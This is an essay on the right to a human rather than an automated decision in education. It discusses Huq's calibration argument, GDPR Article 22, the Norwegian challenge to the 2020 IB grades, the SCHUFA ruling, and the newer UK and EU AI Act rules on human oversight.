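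### How people judge automated decisions

*'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'* (Binns and colleagues, 2018) used three experiments to study how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions across different situations and styles of explanation. Participants worried that the decisions were arbitrary, relied on generalisations from other people, or treated someone without dignity. Some thought it unfair for a system to make any important decision from past data. But reflecting that a decision was automated could also ease people's concerns.

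The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants saw several styles. When they saw only one, differences between the situations obscured any effect of the style. A school therefore cannot count on a better-worded explanation to make an unpopular placement program seem fair.

These reactions are useful evidence about trust, but people can be wrong about whether a procedure is fair. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) also suggests that the public may in time stop preferring human decisions and demand decisions by AI. Some participants in OpRaise's focus groups agreed that people might have more confidence in "a specialised marking tool" than in "AI marking". If a university could remove a complaint by renaming its software, that complaint is a weak basis for a right to a human decision. The complaint that nobody read the essay is a stronger basis, because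 it would still be true whatever the software was called.

### The claim to a better decision

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the way the state reaches its decisions, and wider effects on society. He finds that none justifies a general right, and instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for fair procedure, privacy and equality. In statistics, a program is calibrated when its probabilities match what happens, so that about 70% of the students it gives a 70% chance of passing do pass.

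Huq does not think human decisions are always more dignified. A powerful stranger may judge someone hastily, dislike her, or discuss her failings in front of others. A student with an embarrassing illness might rather enter it on a form than explain it to a teacher she barely knows.

He also argues that human review can leave more people with the wrong result. His example is federal sentencing in the United States, where judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court gave them more discretion in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps widened too.

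Huq himself discusses the strongest example against his view. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when an official made the effort to check. Huq replies that people whose claims the program had correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, could also appeal and might persuade a reviewer. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he applies this to the 2020 exam grades, arguing that wealthier families would be more likely to appeal whether or not their children's grades were wrong. He therefore prefers compulsory audits of the whole system.

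An audit may help people who are later in Catherine Taylor's position, but it does not get Taylor her housing. Huq answers that an error does not by itself wrong anyone, since criminal courts accept a standard of proof that will convict some innocent people. But accepting errors that nobody can identify is different from refusing to correct one that somebody has found. If Amina's school could prove that she deserved an A* in chemistry, the fact that the model was well calibrated would not justify leaving her grade uncorrected.

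People can also be much better than the program. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of these accusations were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% were false. In Psyche, Huq too harshly calls the 44% figure not much better than a coin flip. If one claim in 20 were fraudulent, a coin would be wrong about 95% of the claims it flagged. Claimants in Michigan had good reason to want a person involved, which is consistent with Huq's view that they were owed the better decision, whether a person or a program made it.

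Huq would also keep machines away from "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", and from decisions where nothing suitable can be predicted. He could therefore agree that people should decide whether to expel a student. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people generally involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws of human judgement are not enough to justify replacing it. How much this matters in a school depends on the decision, as with Weizenbaum's similar claim.

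### When the person is slightly worse

The arguments are harder to apply when a human decision is less accurate. Huq describes a program in Flint, Michigan, that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city went back to human decisions and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. A household whose defective pipe stayed in the ground would have had a serious complaint, even though a person had made the decision.

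In a school the difference might be smaller. Suppose the program would misplace 50 of 1,000 pupils and the teachers would misplace 60, including 20 whom the program would also misplace. Letting the teachers decide would spare 30 pupils the program's errors but misplace 40 others. Those 40 could object that the school rejected a method that would have placed them correctly, to give them a human decision they may not have wanted.

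Before anyone knows who the 40 are, each pupil faces an extra 1 in 100 chance of being put in the wrong class. Some would accept that risk to have a human decide, and the school could let families choose. But if the advanced class has only 30 places, a teacher's mistake about one pupil may take a place from another, so the family that chose the teacher would not bear the whole risk.

Answerability gives the school little reason to accept these extra errors, because it could use the program and have a person hear complaints. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument would allow some loss of accuracy in the decisions it covers, such as those of the misconduct panel. But an innocent student expelled by the panel would take little comfort in knowing that its members could have been in her place. A university could reduce this problem by using the more accurate method to determine whether a student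 cheated and having people decide the penalty.

Huq's principle seems too strict for a weekly essay, where a small loss of accuracy matters less. If the program's marks were half a point closer to the right ones than a teacher's, always choosing the better decision would mean giving up the teacher's attention for an improvement no student would notice. A small error matters more in a final degree result, because it can change the student's degree class, which other people rely on.

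### The European right and its exceptions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a limited right to a human decision. They have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a student a university place could meet that test, but choosing her next fractions exercise would not.

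An organisation may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards. In practice, the right may therefore amount to a human review after an automated decision.

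### A grade predicted from a school's history

The International Baccalaureate's 2020 grades tested these rules. In The Japan Times, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms, described the case of Hadrien Pellous, a student at a London school with a graduating class of about 20. Pellous expected 37 points across six subjects and got 28, too few to meet his conditional offers to study engineering at Aberdeen and Exeter. A review of all six grades would have cost about $540.

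Norwegian graduates and their parents complained to their government, and in July the education ministry wrote to the IB (Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research, *Request for information regarding the assessment and awarding model*, 2020). Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. Its data-protection authority asked the IB to confirm that it complied with seven aspects of the regulation, according to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*. The IB had declined to publish its model.

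On 8 August the authority issued a draft order for the IB to redo the grades. O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, explain its three main objections:

- **Fairness:** students could not reasonably have expected the IB to adjust their grades because of how others at their school had done.
- **Transparency:** the IB had not adequately explained how it calculated the grades, although they could affect a student's future.
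- **Accuracy:** the school factor might not reflect a student's own ability or how she would have done in the exam.

The objection about accuracy is harder to apply to a prediction than to an ordinary mark. An exam mark is accurate if it reflects how good the student's answers were, but in 2020 there were no answers to mark. Using a school's history might even make predictions more accurate on average. The authority's objection is more convincing as a demand for evidence about the individual student, like the demand Geddes and others make of courts.

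None of these objections depends on whether a person made the decision. The authority wanted the IB to assess students more fairly and explain how it did so, which is closer to Huq's right to a well-made decision than to a right to one made by a person.

The IB then raised some grades and lowered none. Its lawyers denied that it had broken the regulation, and argued that the British regulator should lead any investigation because the relevant work took place at the IB's Cardiff office. The dispute was unresolved when the law firm Mishcon de Reya published *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) on 28 August. The firm was not neutral, because it was in talks with affected students.

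### When a teacher's input counts

In *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*, Malgorzata Cyndecka argues that the teachers' predicted grades and the examiners' coursework marks do not take the IB's decision outside Article 22. The teachers supplied some of the data, but a formula calculated the result. For a decision to fall outside the article, a person must play a meaningful part in making it, for example by reviewing the result and taking other factors into account.

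Huq reaches a similar conclusion by another route. People choose every program's data and design, so if any human contribution were enough, no decision would ever be automated. The right has to concern what a person does after the program has dealt with the particular student. On that view, several decisions discussed earlier would probably fall as follows:

| Decision | What people did | Solely automated? |
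|---|---|---|
| IB grades, 2020 | Predicted grades and marked coursework before a formula combined them | Probably yes |
| Large A-level classes, 2020 | Ranked students before a formula set the grades | Probably yes |
| Very small A-level classes, 2020 | Chose the grade that the student provisionally received | No |
| Placements that a teacher signs without reading | Approved the program's list | Probably yes |
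| Nadia's placement, if her teacher can change it | Considered the result along with what she knew about Nadia | No |

A decision may count as automated even if a person formally makes it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that scores university applicants could come under Article 22 if admissions staff nearly always reject those with low scores.

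How often staff follow a program is only a rough guide to their involvement. If a program is correct for 98% of students, even a careful teacher should usually agree with it. A school would learn more from a trial with planted errors, like the one that could measure automation bias among examiners.

### Newer rules in Britain and the EU

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. The new rules generally allow organisations to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits when those decisions use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A student must still be able to learn about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling when they judge this. British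 law has therefore moved further from a right to avoid automated decisions towards a right to contest them.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply whether or not a student complains. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they decide admissions, evaluate learning, determine what level of education someone can receive, or detect cheating in tests, with some exceptions for systems that play only a minor part. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and schools must assign that oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those staff must be able to understand the system's limits, override its results and watch for automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties for education until December 2027.

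The Act does not require a person to decide each student's case. A school could meet the oversight requirement by having trained staff monitor a marking program and intervene when necessary, even if nobody checked most students' marks. The Act also covers only AI systems, so it probably excludes a formula that simply averages six test marks. If so, the Act would not require anyone at Nadia's school to oversee its maths rule, although Article 22 could still apply if the placement affected her seriously enough.
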